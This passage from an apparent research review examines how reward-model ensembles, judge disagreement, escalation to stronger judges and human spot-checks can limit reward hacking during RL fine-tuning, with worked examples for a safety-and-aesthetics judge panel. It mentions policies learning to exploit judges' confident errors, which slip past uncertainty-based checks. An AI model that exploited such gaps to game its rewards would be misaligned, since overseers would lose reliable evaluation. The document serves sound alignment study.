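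These uncertainty estimates are fairly easy to apply to a specialist panel, because a safety judge's uncertainty estimate does not depend on the aesthetics score. But *RewardUQ* tested them only on fixed pairs of answers and did not train a policy against them, so it cannot show whether a policy would learn to produce outputs that its judges score too highly with low estimated uncertainty.

Ensembles also have to account for constant gaps between judges' scores, which would otherwise look like disagreement. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem by training the scores to stay centred on zero.

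### Holding the policy back where judges disagree

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used disagreement to control how far a policy may drift from the original model. For each output, training maximizes:

score − variance × log(new probability / original probability)

The variance is calculated from the ensemble's scores for the output. The ordinary version uses 1 instead. Doubling an output's probability adds 0.69 to the penalty when the variance is 1 and 2.77 when it is 4, so it takes a larger gain in score to move the policy towards an output on which the judges disagree.

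Their ensemble had ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model. The layers disagreed about the difference between two answers as well as about each answer's score, so offsets could not explain all the disagreement. The researchers then trained GPT-2 80 times with each version and measured true quality with a larger reward model. The share of policies that ended up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%. Average quality rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, which could be due to chance.

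It's less certain that information about disagreement caused the improvement. On benchmark answers, the median variance was above 3.8. If the variances during training were similar, the cautious version penalized drift about four times as strongly as the ordinary one, apart from any difference in how it treated certain and uncertain outputs. An ordinary run with a uniformly stronger penalty might also have produced fewer bad policies, but Banerjee and colleagues do not report such a run.

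They repeated the experiment with two other language models and three prompted judges, each of which gave a range of scores for a text's writing style. The risk of ending up worse than the original model fell in all six combinations, by 5 to 29 percentage points. But the reward was a random number from the judge's range, and true quality was defined as the middle of that range. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can cope with random noise, but does not test what happens when a judge's whole range is too high. The theory behind the method also assumes that errors average zero.

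A developer could adapt the method to a specialist panel by having a small ensemble for each dimension. If the errors of different dimensions are independent, the variance of the weighted sum is:

variance of the reward = Σᵢ wᵢ² × variance within dimension i

With equal weights on safety and aesthetics, and variances of 0.04 and 0.16, this gives 0.05. A large gap between the safety and aesthetics scores would not change that result. The method requires at least one more judge per dimension, and nobody in these experiments tried it.

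*AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) proposes using disagreement in another way, by giving less weight in training to scores on which judges differ. The proposal is untested because the system, which learns how to divide work among language-model agents, was trained on a single judge's scores in the experiments. A second opinion would still have been useful, because the measured gain from reusing what the system had learned on other tasks depended on who judged it. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality rose by 0.052 according to the judge used in training, but by 0.012 according to the average of three judges, including the original one.

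### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer can replace a doubtful reward with a better one instead of lowering it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined a fast reward model with a slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where answers differ subtly and style can mislead, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 78.9% of the time.

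The fast judge compares two answers at a time. Its uncertainty comes from a single network and measures how much the pair differs from its training data, not how close the two answers are in quality. Two equally good summaries of a familiar kind are hard to separate, but a stronger judge would add little. If the summaries are of an unfamiliar kind, one may be clearly better in a way the fast judge cannot recognize.

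Training then works in four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The fast judge compares every pair and estimates both the difference in reward and its own uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the stronger judge decides which answer is better or declares a tie.
4. The advantage of each answer is its average difference from the others.

If a quarter of the 28 pairs in a group of eight answers exceed the threshold, the stronger judge has to make only seven comparisons.

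The fast judge was significantly less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, so uncertainty did predict its mistakes. Xu and colleagues also compared their method with a fair control, which sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the stronger judge. Choosing pairs by uncertainty gave more accurate preferences and better policies after training.

The gain still depends on the fast judge being uncertain in the cases it is likely to get wrong. As with Jev, the safety judge audited earlier, its confident mistakes never reach the stronger judge.

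This approach should carry over well to a panel of specialist judges if each has its own measure of uncertainty. A safety judge with high uncertainty could forward only the safety question. Forwarding every output on which the safety and aesthetics scores differ would use much of the budget on pictures that are safe but dull.

### Asking people

People can correct errors that all the automatic judges share, but their time costs much more. In Kohli's test, sending every split verdict to a person would have meant 681 reviews per 1,000 items and still left 29 mistakes among the 319 unanimous verdicts. A developer could use some of those reviews on unanimous verdicts instead. If 9.1% of these were wrong, a random sample of 50 would include at least one mistake about 99% of the time. That would show that agreement was unreliable, though it wouldn't find every error.

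According to Kohli, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) instead uses one model's confidence to decide when to involve a person, and offers provable guarantees. It therefore relies on the judge's confidence being informative, much as escalation to a stronger judge does.

Disagreement might also show where new training labels would be most useful, as Gleave and Irving had hoped. Afrin and Shihab tested a version of this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. One set of training runs used prompts on which the judges disagreed strongly, and the other used random prompts. A judge not used in training scored the first set higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three paired runs. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

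The labels in both sets came from the ensemble's own average, so choosing contested prompts added no outside information, and the result is weak evidence of what human labels would have achieved. With a specialist panel, a human labeler would also need a question about one judge's dimension. An answer to "Is this picture safe?" can expose the safety judge's error, but an answer to "Is this picture good?" would also depend on how the labeler weighs safety against other qualities.

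### Keeping several plausible rewards in play

The methods so far try to settle on one reward. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a policy to produce some outputs that suit each plausible reward. Their method, ROSA, scores a group of outputs like this:

value of a group = average over rewards of the highest score that any output in the group receives

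As in MultiMaxPO, the fairness method described earlier, an output's credit is how much the group's value would fall without it. An output that a single judge ranks best is therefore reinforced, while one that every judge ranks second gets no credit.

Developers can also give rewards different probabilities. Suppose two rewards each accept a different answer, and the first has a 75% chance of being correct. With two outputs per group, the ideal policy gives the first answer 75% of the time. With eight, this falls to 54%, because a larger group can more easily cover both answers.

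The researchers tested ROSA on mathematics problems with eight judges, each of which rewarded answers that matched its own target. Six, three or one of the judges had the right target, depending on the run, and the policy had no information about which. ROSA handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training did, and better than two cautious rules, the minimum and the average minus the standard deviation. It also did better on unseen competition problems when scored on whether at least one of several attempts was correct.

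The comparison with the cautious rules is less impressive than it looks, because neither rule suits this kind of disagreement. An answer cannot match both a right and a wrong target, so if a mismatch scores 0, the minimum is 0 for every answer and the policy has nothing to learn from. With three correct judges out of eight, a right answer averages 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.484, so the other rule, which subtracts the standard deviation from the average, gives it −0.109. This penalty for disagreement therefore ranks the right answer below one that all eight judges reject, which scores 0.

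ROSA may leave a user who receives a single answer worse off, a drawback that its results partly obscure. If only one judge in eight is right and each wrong judge has a different target, a policy that covers all eight gives the right answer about one time in eight. Covering all eight is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep the best.

### Judges of different dimensions

None of these studies tested whether disagreement between judges of different dimensions, such as safety and aesthetics, predicts that either judge is wrong. The closest experiments are two others by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which the rewards differ because they favour different things.

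In one experiment, a small network wrote sequences of whole numbers. One reward favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards cancelled when averaged, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to write both kinds of sequence. In the other experiment, four rewards each accepted correct mathematics solutions of a different length. The model trained with ROSA produced solutions of all four lengths and was correct as often as the model given ordinary training, which mostly produced solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters.

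In these tasks, each output only has to satisfy one reward, but a picture of a nurse usually has to be both safe and faithful to the prompt. Suppose the scores of the earlier pictures A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.2, 0.9) and C (0.5, 0.5) are for fidelity and safety. With two pictures per group, a policy that draws A and B equally often has an average value of 0.725 under ROSA, while one that always draws C has 0.5. ROSA would therefore favour the first policy, even though half its pictures score only 0.2 for safety. Letting different pictures satisfy different rewards makes sense for matters of taste, but every picture has to meet a safety requirement.

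PG-OT's joint domination rate compares judges of different kinds and treats a fall in the other judges' scores as a sign of hacking. But a fall can also reflect a real trade-off. To tell the two apart, researchers could collect outputs from several stages of training and have people rate each dimension separately. They could then compare the judges' errors on the outputs with the most unusual combinations of scores and on an equal number of random outputs. Including outputs chosen by each judge's uncertainty would show whether comparing dimensions adds anything beyond a single judge's uncertainty.
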